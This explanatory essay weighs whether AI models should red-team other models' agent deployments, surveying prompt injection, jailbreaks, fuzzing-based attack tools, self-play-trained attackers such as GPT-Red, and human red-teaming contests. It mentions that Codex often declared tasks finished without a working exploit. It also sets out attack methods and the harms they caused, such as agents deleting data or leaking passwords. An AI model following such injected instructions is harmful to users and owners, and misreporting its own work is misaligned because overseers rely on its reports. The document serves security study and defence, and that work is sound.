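# Should AI Models Help Red-Team Other AI Models' Agent Deployments?

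## Agents, attacks and the argument for testing by models

Automated red-teaming is the use of one AI model to attack another, with the permission of the system's owner, so that the owner learns of weaknesses before a real attacker does. Developers first applied it to chatbots and now apply it to agents. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines an agent roughly as software that prompts a model, carries out the action the model selects, adds the result to the next prompt and repeats the process until the task is complete. A successful attack on an agent can do more damage than one on a chatbot, because an agent can send messages, run code and move money, while a chatbot can only produce text. NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a public contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13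 leading models. At least one attack succeeded against every model. Some developers already use AI models for part of this attacking work, and whether that is wise depends on what the models find and what people do with the findings.

### A support agent and how to attack it

In an invented example, an online furniture shop runs a support agent that reads the shop's email, looks up orders, answers customers and issues refunds of up to £200 without staff approval. A customer writes that a chair arrived broken. The software around the model assembles one long text made up of the shop's instructions, including its refund rules, followed by the email and a list of tools the model may call. The model outputs a request to look up the order. The software runs the lookup and adds the record to the text. The model then requests a refund, and the software passes the request to the payment system.

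The harness is this surrounding software, which feeds the model information, runs its tool calls and keeps its state. The model, the harness, the shop's data and the agent's permissions together make up the agent deployment. The distinction between model and harness matters for security because the model can request a refund but can't issue one. A harness without proper checks might pass on a £2,000 refund that a better one would block.

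NIST's *Technical Blog* on agent hijacking, by staff of the agency's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), traces agents' vulnerability to the way they combine a developer's trusted instructions and outside data in a single input. Older software has had the same problem wherever a hacker could pass off commands as data. Prompt injection is the version that affects language models, in which text makes a model follow instructions it should ignore.

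In a direct prompt injection, the attacker is the person the agent is serving. For example, a customer whose return period ended last year might write an email that gets the model to ignore the shop's refund rules and issue a refund. An indirect prompt injection arrives in content that the agent reads while doing something else. Suppose a stranger with no order emails the shop instructions meant for the agent. Later, the agent searches the mailbox for messages about a customer's sofa, finds the stranger's email and follows the instructions. It might send the stranger a refund or the customer's home address, and the customer might never find out.

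*Not what you've signed up for* (2023) presented the indirect attack as new and demonstrated it on purpose-built applications and Microsoft's Bing Chat. The attack has since appeared in office software. Zhu and Yang (2026), in *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems*, cite the EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. A crafted email could use the flaw to make the assistant retrieve confidential company information and send it out.

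In a jailbreak, a customer uses the shop's agent to get help that the model's developer trained it to refuse, such as directions for making a weapon. The harm lies in the text of the reply, not in an action such as issuing a refund. Jailbreaks and injections overlap in practice, since wording that gets past a model's refusals can also work inside an injection.

Developers try to close these holes by training models to rank their sources, so that the shop's instructions outweigh a customer's and a customer's outweigh whatever a web page contains. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) calls this ranking the instruction hierarchy. But a model learns the ranking through training, and still fails to apply it on some inputs. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (OpenAI, 2025), which is about the company's browser agent, likens prompt injection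 to online scams and calls it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". If nobody can prove that the support agent is safe, its owner has to look for the inputs on which it fails.

### Attacking model, target and judge

NIST's glossary entry for *artificial intelligence red-teaming* defines it as a "structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities". People can write the attacks by hand, models can generate them, or people can write a first batch and have models produce more. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI has used all three methods. When models do the red-teaming, NIST distinguishes three roles: an attacker, a target and a judge.

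Say the shop's two security staff want to know whether a stranger could get an undeserved refund by email. They build a copy of the support agent, with made-up orders and a payment system that moves no money. The target is this whole copy, both the model and its harness. They ask the attacking model to get a refund for someone who bought nothing, and they let it write only the body of a single email. The attacking model drafts the email, the target processes it, and the judge checks the test ledger for a refund. If there is none, the attacking model receives a record of what the target did and writes a new draft. An attack that changes in response to the target's behaviour is called an adaptive attack.

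A few lines of code can serve as the judge here by checking whether a refund appears in the ledger. Other goals are harder to check. To decide whether the agent misled a customer about their legal rights, the staff would probably need a second model as judge, and that model would make mistakes.

The staff also choose how much the attacking model may see and change, and the results depend heavily on that choice. Wallace and colleagues let theirs alter a single tool response or a small set of unprivileged files, and automatically reject attacks that go further. Zhu and Yang let theirs plant one piece of content, but it cannot intervene once the agent has started. OpenAI gave the attacker it trained against the Atlas browser agent unusual access. After each draft, a simulator shows the attacker the target's full reasoning and actions, which the company does not disclose to outside users. A real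 thief probing the support agent would see only its replies and whether the money arrived.

### Benchmarks, penetration tests and monitoring

A fixed benchmark runs the same list of attacks against every system, which makes it easy to repeat and good for comparison. But the list doesn't change while developers improve their models against it. CAISI measured the resulting gap between existing and new attacks with AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces from ETH Zurich in which an agent encounters planted instructions while doing a legitimate task. NIST reports that the strongest existing attack hijacked an agent running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 11% of scenarios. Testers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote attacks specifically for that model. The best of these worked in 81% of scenarios, on tasks the testers had set aside while writing the attacks.

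People wrote those attacks, so the result shows the value of adapting attacks to the target, whether a person or a model does it. AgentDojo's fixed list of attacks will become outdated, but its simulated workplaces remain useful because they can also host an attacking model, as they do for Zhu and Yang. Standards bodies treat red-teaming separately from automated evaluations. For example, NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, excludes red-teaming from its guidance on automated evaluations.

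Penetration testing is the older practice of attacking a computer system with permission. By one definition in NIST's *penetration testing*, it often involves real attacks on real systems and data, and most tests look for combinations of flaws that give more access than any single flaw would. A penetration tester at the furniture shop would try staff passwords, the mail server and the payment provider's connection. An attacking model of the kind described above instead writes text for another model to read. For this reason, some experts consider prompt attacks closer to stress-testing software than to traditional red-teaming, according to *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean* from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. Agents make the two practices more alike, because a planted sentence can now lead to a command being run on somebody's computer, but the shop would still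 need both kinds of test.

Live monitoring begins after launch. NIST sorts the monitoring of deployed AI systems into six categories, one of which covers whether the system continues to work as intended. For the support agent, a monitor might flag a sudden run of refunds to new accounts. The monitor sees real traffic, which no test copy fully reproduces, but it can't flag an attack until one happens, and by then the money may be gone. Red-teaming can provide examples of how agents are led into harm before a real attack occurs. Zhu and Yang record the sequences of actions that led their test agents into harm and use them to build a check that intervenes when a working agent begins a similar sequence.

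### From hand-written attacks to trained attackers

Early red-teaming of language models relied on people, and Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, released 38,961 of the resulting attacks. In the same year Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, used a model to write the attacks. DeepMind's Gopher generated half a million questions for a chatbot built on Gopher, and a smaller version of Gopher, trained to recognise offensive text, flagged 18,444 of the replies, or 3.7%. The methods of 2023 used the result of one attack to shape the next. Yu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *GPTFUZZER*, adapted fuzzing, a technique from 1990 in which testers feed a program many generated and mutated inputs and keep those that cause failures. Their tool starts with a pool of jailbreaks written by people, alters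 them and adds the successful variants to the pool. In *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (2023), the attacking model writes a new prompt after each failed attempt, using its previous prompt, the target's reply and the judge's score. Both methods leave the attacking model unchanged, whereas reinforcement learning trains it to produce more successful attacks by rewarding those that work. Perez and colleagues had already tried this on their chatbot, and in December 2025 OpenAI announced an attacker it had trained this way against Atlas. Several more followed in 2026. *PISmith* (2026) targets models with defences against injection, while OpenAI's GPT-Red trains against defending models that are learning at the same time. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) addresses targets so robust that a new attacker has too few successes to learn from.

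### Six premises

The argument for having models write attacks starts with a shortage of skilled testers. Good attacks take a long time to write, and new models and versions arrive faster than testers can work through them. Yu and colleagues argued this for jailbreaks. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), the announcement that accompanied the paper by Wallace and colleagues, extends the point to agents and adds that human testers cannot produce enough attacks, or varied enough ones, to train a more robust model. In its account of Atlas, OpenAI also argues that a developer should be able to find and fix an exploit before outsiders find it, because the developer can see inside its own models, knows its own defences and has a great deal of computing power.

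That story is plausible, but it depends on several unargued assumptions. The argument that AI models should help red-team agent deployments needs six premises.

1. Attacking models find real weaknesses. For the shop, a real weakness is one that an outsider could use against the support agent as it actually runs, with a result the shop would mind. The premise fails if the attacks depend on access that no outsider has, such as the power to rewrite the shop's own instructions. Wallace and colleagues warn that agents have many ways to "cheat" like this. It fails too if the attacks work only on the test copy, or achieve nothing worse than an odd phrase in a reply. And if a competent tester would have found them all in an afternoon, the weaknesses would be real but the shop would have no need of a model.

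2. The results can be measured. The shop wants to know whether its agent resists attack better this month than last. The usual figure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts, or of scenarios, in which an attack achieves its goal. It misleads if the judge misreads outcomes, or if it rises and falls with the number of tries the attacker gets. A low figure may also mean only that the attacker was weak: NIST cautions that current evaluations may underestimate what is open to people with "more time, resourcing, or luck".

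3. The search is wide enough, even when attacker and target are related. Width here means technique coverage, the share of known kinds of attack for which the search found at least one that works. A high success rate does not guarantee it. When Perez and colleagues trained their attacker hardest, it drew offensive replies more than 40% of the time, but 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible". It had found one trick and stayed with it. Relatedness is a separate worry. Two models share a training lineage when they have weights, a developer or training data in common, or when one has learned from the other's outputs. Training that left the support agent open to some trick might leave a related attacker unlikely ever to try it. The premise is false if a search can come back nearly empty while whole families of attack remain open to an outsider.

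4. What the search finds gets fixed. The developer can train the model on the successful attacks so that it learns to resist them, which is adversarial training, and the shop can change the harness, for example by requiring a person to approve refunds to new accounts. But the model may learn to resist only the attacks it has seen. Or it may become so wary that honest customers cannot get their money back. There are duller ways to fail as well. The shop rents its model from a developer with thousands of other clients, and its report may sit in a queue.

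5. The attacking model stays within authorised limits. The shop can permit attacks on its own test copy. It has no right to permit them on its payment provider or on its customers' mailboxes. One test email that reaches a real customer, or one attack that runs on against a supplier's system, would count against the premise, and so would an outsider who steals the attacking model or talks it into working for them. OpenAI keeps GPT‑Red separate from the models it deploys for this last reason.

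6. Defenders gain more than attackers do. A tool that finds holes in the support agent is dual use, because it serves a thief as well as it serves the shop. The owner has some advantages: it can test before launch, see more of the target and repair what it finds. The thief needs only one hole that the owner missed, and may get help from the testing itself. In OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024), the company acknowledges that exposing a jailbreak that is not yet widely known could speed up misuse. The premise is false if people with the same tools break into agents faster than owners can repair them. The answer may differ from one owner to the next: it could be true for OpenAI and false for a furniture shop with two security staff.

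## What search and fuzzing tools have found in agents

The tools described here attack using capable models that anyone with an account can rent, without the special training that OpenAI gave GPT-Red. They add a program around the model that controls how much information about the target the model receives, which draft attacks to keep, and when to stop. Several have designs based on fuzzing.

### Fuzzing an agent

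*VeriGrey* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes fuzzing as a biased random search that mutates a few sample inputs, called seeds, until some of the mutated inputs make the target fail. A black-box fuzzer uses only the target's outward behaviour, while a grey-box fuzzer also records some of what happens inside, usually which branches of the code each input reaches. An input that reaches a new branch becomes a seed for further changes, even if it caused no failure. The method has worked very well on ordinary software. OSS-Fuzz, a public fuzzing service, has found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities across 1,000 open-source projects.

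Fuzzing an agent requires different mutations from fuzzing ordinary software. Flipping random characters in an email produces a misspelt email, which the agent will probably ignore. A language model makes the changes instead, so that each new version is still readable prose.

Fuzzers for agents also need different feedback. Branch coverage reveals little about an agent, because much the same harness code runs whether the agent reads a product list or a password file. Zhang and colleagues record the sequence of tool calls instead. If an injection fails but leads to a new sequence of calls, their fuzzer keeps the injection and works on it further.

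The crash is the hardest part of software fuzzing to replace when testing agents. A program that fails often stops, which the fuzzer can detect, but an agent that refunds the wrong person moves on to the next email. The tester therefore has to name the unwanted action in advance and write a check for it, such as a search of the furniture shop's test ledger. The fuzzer may find a new way to cause a harm on the tester's list, but it will miss any harm that nobody listed.

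With those changes, the loop is the same one the shop's staff ran by email: propose an attack, run the target, judge the outcome, and revise. The tools differ mainly in how much of each run the attacking model can read and how they choose the next draft to work on.

### Attacks in simulated workplaces

*AgentVigil* (Wang, Siu and colleagues, 2025), first released as AgentXploit, is a black-box fuzzer for indirect prompt injection. A small model, GPT-4o-mini, rewrites or combines existing injections. The program scores each new version by how often it works, with a bonus for succeeding on a task where every earlier version failed. The only feedback from the target is whether the attack worked.

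The researchers tested their fuzzer in AgentDojo's simulated workplaces, against an agent running on OpenAI's o3-mini. The benchmark's own handwritten attacks succeeded in 38% of scenarios, and the fuzzer reached 71%. Most of that gain came from the team's starting collection of injections, gathered from online sources and earlier research, which reached 63% before the fuzzer changed anything. The search added more on a set of web-browsing tasks with GPT-4o, where it raised the success rate from 54% to 70%.

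A newer and quite different tool now uses the AgentXploit name. In *AgentXploit*, Liang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) report that the tool's injection-writing component succeeded in 79.2% of AgentDojo scenarios on GPT-4.1, against 52.7% for AgentVigil on the same model. The figure fell to 49.6% when they replaced their chosen seeds with a pool of published ones, so automated search still depends heavily on what people have already collected.

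Better feedback also helps. Zhang and colleagues compared their grey-box tool with a black-box fuzzer they wrote based on AgentVigil. Each tool could run the agent up to 100 times for each of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks. When the agent used GPT-4.1, the grey-box tool achieved 70.7% of the attacker's goals at least once, and the black-box tool achieved 37.7%. Tailoring each injection to the agent's current task accounted for much of the difference. The record of tool calls mattered most for goals that AgentDojo rates as hard, where removing it reduced success from 43.3% to 21.6%.

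All these tools search through sentences. An older kind of attack works on tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads, and uses the target's weights to calculate which substitutions would push it towards the attacker's goal. The resulting text looks like gibberish, but it worked well in jailbreak research. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, compared the two approaches on 80 AgentDojo task pairs, each combining a user's task with an attacker's goal. In the language-based search, GPT-5 wrote several drafts at a time, a smaller model scored the target's responses, and the search continued with only the most promising attacks.

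Against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the language-based search succeeded in 45.2% of attempts. The gradient-based search succeeded in 24.1%, despite having full access to the model's weights. That access may have contributed almost nothing. In a follow-up on two of the four workplaces, choosing the substitutions at random succeeded in about 33% of attempts, compared with about 25% for choosing them by gradient. A company that rents its model can't see the weights, and neither can an attacker targeting it, but both lose little by working without them.

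GPT-5 was much harder to attack. The best language-based search succeeded in 4.7% of attempts, though with four tries it succeeded at least once on 30% of the task pairs. The search also needed a strong attacking model. When GPT-5-mini wrote the attacks, the success rate fell from 45.2% to 10.7% against Qwen and from 4.7% to 0.4% against GPT-5. Safety training also made GPT-5-mini a less effective attacker. About 47% of its outputs were empty or refusals before the researchers adjusted its instructions, and about 23% were afterwards. Sometimes it wrote a properly formed injection that warned the target not to trust the injection.

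A search like this starts from scratch on every task. PIMiner, which Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Against Agent*, built around Claude Opus 4.7, keeps notes. After each batch of attacks, a model reads the results and writes up which approaches worked, on which targets, and where they failed. For each new scenario, the program gives the attacking model up to three relevant notes and ten tries. The model's weights never change. The team built up the notes on practice scenarios with four target models, then tested nine models on fresh scenarios from AgentDojo and IPIArena, a benchmark covering tool use, browsing and coding. These are the results for four of the nine:

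| Target model | IPIArena scenarios breached (of 21) | AgentDojo scenarios breached (of 30) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16 | 26 |
| GPT-5.1 | 13 | 16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 | 1 |

Of these four models, only Sonnet 4.5 had been a practice target, so the notes were useful against unfamiliar models. But the samples are very small, and 13 breaches in 21 scenarios is compatible with a true rate from about 40% to 80%. The gap between Opus 4.5 and the rest is too wide to be chance, but the order of the other three is less certain.

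### MUZZLE and the choice of where to attack

In most of these tests, the benchmark decides where the planted text goes. A real attacker has to choose the spot, and a website may have dozens. *MUZZLE* (Syros, Rose and colleagues) automates this step for agents that operate a web browser. The tool first monitors the agent during a harmless task and ranks the parts of each page by how much they seem to matter to the agent. It then writes an injection for the most promising spot, runs the agent again and has a model judge the result. If the attack fails, the tool revises the text or tries another spot. GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo carried out the attacks.

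The tests ran in a sandbox of working web applications, including a code-hosting site, a discussion forum, a classified-ads site and a database manager. Attacks worked best in replies and comments, which anyone with an ordinary account can post. Searching for attacks requires more access, because the attacker has to read the traffic between the agent and its model. An outsider can get that access by running their own copy of the agent.

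Syros and colleagues report 44 distinct attacks, each checked by hand. That figure equals the number of successful runs out of 100, and many of those runs reached the same goal on the same site, so it is not a count of separate vulnerabilities. The tool achieved all ten of the attacker's goals at least once, including deleting a code repository and giving a user's password to a fake login page. In another 27 runs, the agent took up the attacker's goal but didn't complete it.

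In three of the 44 successes, the agent moved from one application to another, so a test confined to one site at a time would have missed them. In two, an agent browsing classified ads went to the separate database manager and deleted a table of orders. In the third, an agent managing a code repository logged in to the forum with the user's stored password and deleted the user's account.

The most useful finding for a developer may be that the attack success rate differed between harnesses. On the code-hosting site, the team ran two open-source agents with the same model, GPT-4o. BrowserUse, which plans and acts in a single loop, completed the attacker's goal in three of 15 runs, while Agent-E completed it in seven. Agent-E has one component that plans and another that operates the browser, and the planner receives only a report of whether each step succeeded. Once an injection had taken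 over the browsing component, the planner had no information about what that component was doing. A developer could fix this design flaw without changing the model.

MUZZLE also outperformed an earlier benchmark's fixed attack template, succeeding in 86.7% of runs compared with 20%. But the team chose goals that MUZZLE had already achieved, so the size of the gap is weak evidence of how much better it is in general.

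### Real products and ordinary code flaws

Zhang and colleagues also tested their fuzzer on software in real use. One target was Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, running its normal models at the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash. In the scenario, a programmer had connected the agent to an outside security scanner that an attacker secretly controlled. The fuzzer achieved nine of ten harmful goals, including stealing login keys, and the black-box version achieved six. The harness was part of the problem, because many of the agent's tools could reach only the project folder but its command line could reach the rest of the machine. The test somewhat favored the attacker, since the researchers had approved every action in advance and no user was there to refuse one. When they limited the agent to the tools its task needed, the fuzzer achieved five goals instead of nine.

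The other target was OpenClaw, a personal assistant whose users can download add-ons called skills from a public registry. The team took ten skills that security scanners had flagged as malicious or as possible prompt injections. In their original form, only one got the assistant to misbehave. After the fuzzer rewrote them, with at most 20 runs for each, all ten worked on an assistant running Kimi K2.5, nine on Claude Opus 4.6 and eight on GPT-5.2. A defender who tested only the published skills would have badly underestimated the risk.

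In both cases the researchers attacked their own installations. The clearest outside confirmation comes from work on a more familiar kind of bug, in which a program passes a user's text into a sensitive operation without checking it. In an agent, the text goes through a language model first. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Make Agent Defeat Agent*, wrote a fuzzer for such bugs. It finds dangerous operations in the agent's code, such as running a database command, and traces the functions that lead to them. A language model then writes ordinary-looking requests that should make the agent call those functions, and the fuzzer adjusts them until one reaches the dangerous operation.

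Liu and colleagues ran it on 20 popular open-source agent applications and found 34 previously unknown flaws in 14 of them. All 34 were exploitable, and some would let an outsider take over the server. Existing tools had missed 24 of the flaws. The team reported the flaws to the developers, and 23 have received CVE numbers, which identify entries in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities. A CVE number doesn't mean a flaw has been fixed, but the developers of at least one application fixed theirs. Its document-search tool had been running part of the user's message as code.

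In *Autonomy Comes with Costs*, Luo, Dai and colleagues used a similar method to look for requests that make an agent exhaust its memory, storage or other resources until it stops serving anyone. They found 36 previously unknown flaws in 16 of 20 open-source agents, 15 of which have CVE numbers.

The newer AgentXploit combines the two lines of work. One model reads the agent's source code and looks for a path from text an outsider controls to an operation that could do damage. A second model tries to exploit that path on a running copy, using only the access an outsider would have, and a separate program checks whether it worked. Liang and colleagues tested AgentXploit on 72 known flaws in 12 open-source projects, and it found and exploited 59.3% of them. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, using the same underlying model, managed 38.4%, or 46.3% when it was allowed to read and write as much text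 as AgentXploit. Codex often gave up early, declaring the job finished without a working exploit in 92 of its 216 standard runs.

The 72 flaws were already public, so the model's training data may have included some of them. AgentXploit also found eight flaws that were not on the list. When the researchers checked all five of its reports on one project, two were false alarms. A company with two security staff would have to set aside time to weed those out.

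### Are these real weaknesses?

A fair objection to the first premise is that most of these attacks succeeded in simulations, against small or outdated models. Much of the evidence comes from AgentDojo, whose offices and banks are simulated. AgentVigil's "real-world" case study used a local copy of a shopping site. The open models in the comparison by Hofer and colleagues had only four billion parameters. The commercial targets named here range from o3-mini, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. By December 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each had a newer flagship model than any of their own on that list.

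Newer models may resist these attacks better. PIMiner's attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in only two of 51 test scenarios. If every later model did at least as well in every setting, tools of this kind would soon find little.

The OpenClaw results count against that hope. The assistant ran on Opus 4.6, the successor to Opus 4.5, and still followed harmful instructions in nine of ten rewritten skills. The two tests used different attackers and tasks, so they don't show that the newer model is weaker. A more likely explanation is that users choose to install skills, so a skill's instructions look more legitimate than a stranger's email. A model that resists attacks in one deployment can be easy to mislead in another, so the shop should still test its own agent even if the model scores well on a benchmark.

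The code flaws are the strongest evidence for the premise. They were in installed applications, outsiders could reach them through ordinary requests, and their consequences were much more serious than an odd phrase in a reply. A better model might pass along fewer harmful requests, but the unsafe code would remain. It is less clear that only an attacking model could have found the flaws. Unchecked input is among the oldest problems in software security, and a skilled reviewer might have caught many of them by reading the code.

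For prompt injection, the evidence supports the narrower claim that off-the-shelf models can find working attacks on real agent software, at least in the versions researchers installed and tested. Those attacks may no longer work, but the search can be repeated fairly quickly and cheaply on a current model. One successful MUZZLE run took about 15 minutes. Wang, Yin and colleagues report that querying the target models while PIMiner built up its notes cost about $20, not including a subscription for the attacking model.

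## Trained attacking models compared with human testers

OpenAI trained GPT-Red specifically to attack agents, whereas the search tools rely on general-purpose models. The company reports that GPT-Red far outperformed people on the same scenarios. Earlier comparisons of people with automated attacks gave mixed results, so the outcome depends heavily on how each test counted success and what resources each side had.

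### How self-play trains an attacker

Self-play is a form of reinforcement learning in which a model improves by competing against opponents that are also improving. Chess and Go programs learned this way by playing copies of themselves. In red-teaming, an attacker tries to hijack agents, while a group of defending models try to do their work without being hijacked.

One round of training with the furniture shop's support agent might go as follows. The training program picks a task, such as answering the shop's email, and a defending model to do it. It chooses a place where an outsider could plant text, such as the body of an email, and gives the attacker a goal, such as getting a customer's address. The attacker tries drafts on the defender and submits one final attack. If the attack breaks the rules, for example by altering something no outsider could reach, the attacker gets no reward.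 Otherwise the program inserts the attack and the defender continues its task. The attacker gets a reward if the attack works, and the defender gets one if it resists the attack and finishes its original task, so refusing to read email earns it nothing. The program then adjusts both models to make the rewarded behaviour more likely.

In smaller trial runs, Wallace and colleagues saw the attacker's success rate rise and fall repeatedly as the attacker found an approach that worked, the defender learned to resist it, and the attacker moved on to another. The attacker's attempts to override the defender's instructions were crude early in training and became more elaborate. Later versions of the attacker also did better against nearly every version of the defender, old or new, which suggests that the attacker was gaining general skill. Training against a single defender tended to produce a much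 narrower attacker, so OpenAI trained GPT-Red against many defenders, including its own models up to GPT-5.5.

GPT-Red started as GPT-5.5. OpenAI trained it to attack other models using roughly as much computing power as it had used for the reinforcement learning of its recent commercial models, an amount very few companies could afford.

During an attack, GPT-Red can write and run code and query the target repeatedly. In training, it sometimes received the target's full run after an attack, and often the probability the target had given to each token. Those probabilities can show that a failed draft came close to working. In a separate experiment with an untrained attacker, Wallace and colleagues found that testing and revising drafts in sequence worked better than making the same number of independent attempts.

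### GPT-Red's results

For its main test, OpenAI recreated a public contest that the security company Gray Swan ran in late 2025, the same contest that NIST described. Each scenario gave the attacker a place to plant text and a harmful action to cause. The scenarios and goals differed from those in GPT-Red's training, and the target was GPT-5.1. In announcing the model, OpenAI reported that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for people.

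Another test compared GPT-Red with an ordinary GPT-5.5. Both attacked OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running on GPT-5.4 mini, in ten scenarios where the goal was to make it send out private data. Each attacker had three runs, and could choose which scenario to work on next and apply what it had learned from earlier ones. They made similar progress on the easy scenarios, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red kept finding attacks. Since both models had the same tools, this is fairly good evidence that GPT-Red's training helped, although ten scenarios is a small sample.

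The most realistic test took place in OpenAI's office, where an agent built by Andon Labs runs a vending machine. The agent chats with customers on Slack, keeps track of stock, sets prices and orders products. OpenAI gave GPT-Red a description of the system and a simulation to practise on, then let it attack the real agent. GPT-Red achieved all three of its goals, which were to get the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, to order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and to cancel another customer's order. OpenAI disclosed the weaknesses, and new safeguards were in testing by the time of the announcement.

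The agent was live and had real customers, so the result is partial evidence against the claim that attacking models succeed only in simulations. But GPT-Red had practised on a close replica, which an outsider would have had to build. The attack was also fairly ordinary. It used a message with faked details to impersonate a trusted administrator. A competent human tester might have tried that early in testing, and OpenAI published no human attempt for comparison.

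### What the 84% and the 13% measure

The original contest's records provide a check on the human figure. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 8,648 successful attacks, from which the organisers kept a sample of up to nine for each combination of model and scenario. The sample includes 109 attacks on GPT-5.1. Twelve scenarios could have supplied at most 108, so contestants must have broken GPT-5.1 in at least 13 of the 41 scenarios, or about 32%. The true share is probably higher, because GPT-5.1 joined the contest partway through and wasn't a target in every scenario.

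The 13% therefore can't be the share of scenarios in which at least one contestant succeeded. The announcement doesn't explain how OpenAI calculated the figure, but the paper compares average attack success rates, so 13% is plausibly how often a single human-written attack worked on GPT-5.1. If that average includes attacks that people wrote for other models, it understates how well people could do against GPT-5.1. This reading fits another of OpenAI's results, in which GPT-5.5 did about as well as people when it had to write its attack without first trying it on the target.

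Contestants and GPT-Red also had different information about the target. Contestants could read the conversation up to the planted text, knew the exact action they had to cause, and saw the agent's response to each draft before submitting it for judging. GPT-Red's tools can provide more, including token probabilities and feedback from judge models. GPT-Red had also practised on a range of OpenAI models, whereas contestants faced GPT-5.1 under a false name, along with a dozen other models.

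Incentives also differed, because the contestants were competing for a share of $40,000. They chose their own targets and could give up on any scenario that looked hopeless, while OpenAI set GPT-Red to work on all of them. The 50 most active of the 464 contestants were responsible for about 88% of the activity. They all also had to conceal their attacks, so that the agent's final reply gave the user no hint of a problem. The announcement doesn't mention whether GPT-Red had to do the same.

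OpenAI built the attacking model, trained the target, ran the replica and judged the results. Outsiders can't repeat the test because the company keeps GPT-Red for internal use. But in a footnote, OpenAI's Wallace and colleagues caution that GPT-Red is not necessarily better than people in general, since people may find new scenarios or kinds of attack that it does not consider.

The comparison between GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 avoids most of these problems. In the contest scenarios, GPT-Red succeeded more often than GPT-5.5 with the same number of test queries, so the training did produce a better attacker. GPT-Red very probably beats a typical contestant too. It is much less clear whether it beats all the contestants combined, which may be the more important question for a developer because a popular agent will face many attackers.

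### Contests in which people did better

An earlier Gray Swan contest, held over a month in spring 2025, gives an idea of how much a large group of human testers can find. In *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025) report that nearly 2,000 people, competing for $171,800 in prizes, made 1.8 million attacks on agents built on 22 models. More than 62,000 succeeded. Each of the 44 scenarios had its own forbidden behaviour, such as revealing another patient's medical records, and contestants got every model to misbehave in every scenario.

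The organisers then selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and tried them on 19 models, including two that had not been in the contest. The attacks made most of the models perform nearly all of the targeted behaviours within 10 to 100 tries. Attacks collected in a contest can thus remain useful for testing at least some later models.

The late-2025 contest had less lopsided results. Contestants broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios that counted towards the final results, but broke Claude Opus 4.5 in only 13, despite about 12,000 attempts. PIMiner, the note-keeping search tool described earlier, succeeded against Opus 4.5 in only one of 21 IPIArena scenarios, but it had ten tries at each, while the contestants averaged more than 300. For every model, successes kept rising roughly in line with attempts, so the contestants showed no sign of running out of ideas.

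A few people contributed far more than the rest. Dziemian and colleagues found one group of 63 nearly identical attacks, all from the same person, that together worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. A developer who hires two or three testers might easily miss someone like that, whereas an open contest has a reasonable chance of attracting them.

Unlike either contest, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) compared people with an automated attacker, as part of a study of 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Its human contest drew more than 500 people and had a top prize of $8,000. The automated attacker was a search program in which Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote and revised the attacks, with up to 800 queries to the target. The two sides had 29 scenarios in common, which paired AgentDojo tasks with various models and defences. People succeeded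 in all 29, and the search program succeeded in 69% of them.

That result counts a scenario as broken if any participant broke it, and hundreds of people may have tried some scenarios, while the search had only one run at each. Nasr and colleagues note this and expect that several independent runs would have helped the search considerably. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, slightly more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search.

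In October 2025, a general-purpose model with a good search program was about as effective as a dedicated contestant and less effective than a crowd. GPT-Red appeared nine months later and had special training, so its results don't contradict these. Milad Nasr, who organised the 2025 study, also co-wrote the GPT-Red paper.

### The value of persistence

The largest dataset in favour of automation comes from Crucible, a website where people practise attacking AI systems, mostly by trying to extract secrets from protected chatbots. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts on 30 of the site's challenges. Mulla, Dawson and colleagues work for Dreadnode, the company that runs Crucible. Users solved 69.5% of the challenges they tried when they automated at least part of their work, compared with 47.6% when they worked entirely by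 hand.

Automation here means a person ran a script. Some scripts adapted to the target's replies, but others simply worked through variations on a prompt, so the figures don't measure how well AI models attack. They are better evidence that persistence helps. Automated sessions averaged about 470 attempts and manual ones eight. In one case, a script failed 613 times before it got the chatbot to reveal the contents of a hidden database table. Mulla and colleagues think a person working by hand would probably have given up on the approach after a few dozen failures.

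Successful manual solutions took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 11.6 for automated ones. Much of that difference may come from the choice of challenge, since people have little reason to script something they can solve by hand in two minutes. The gap in success rates is also hard to interpret, because people who write scripts are probably more skilled and determined than the average visitor, and 41% of the site's users never solved anything.

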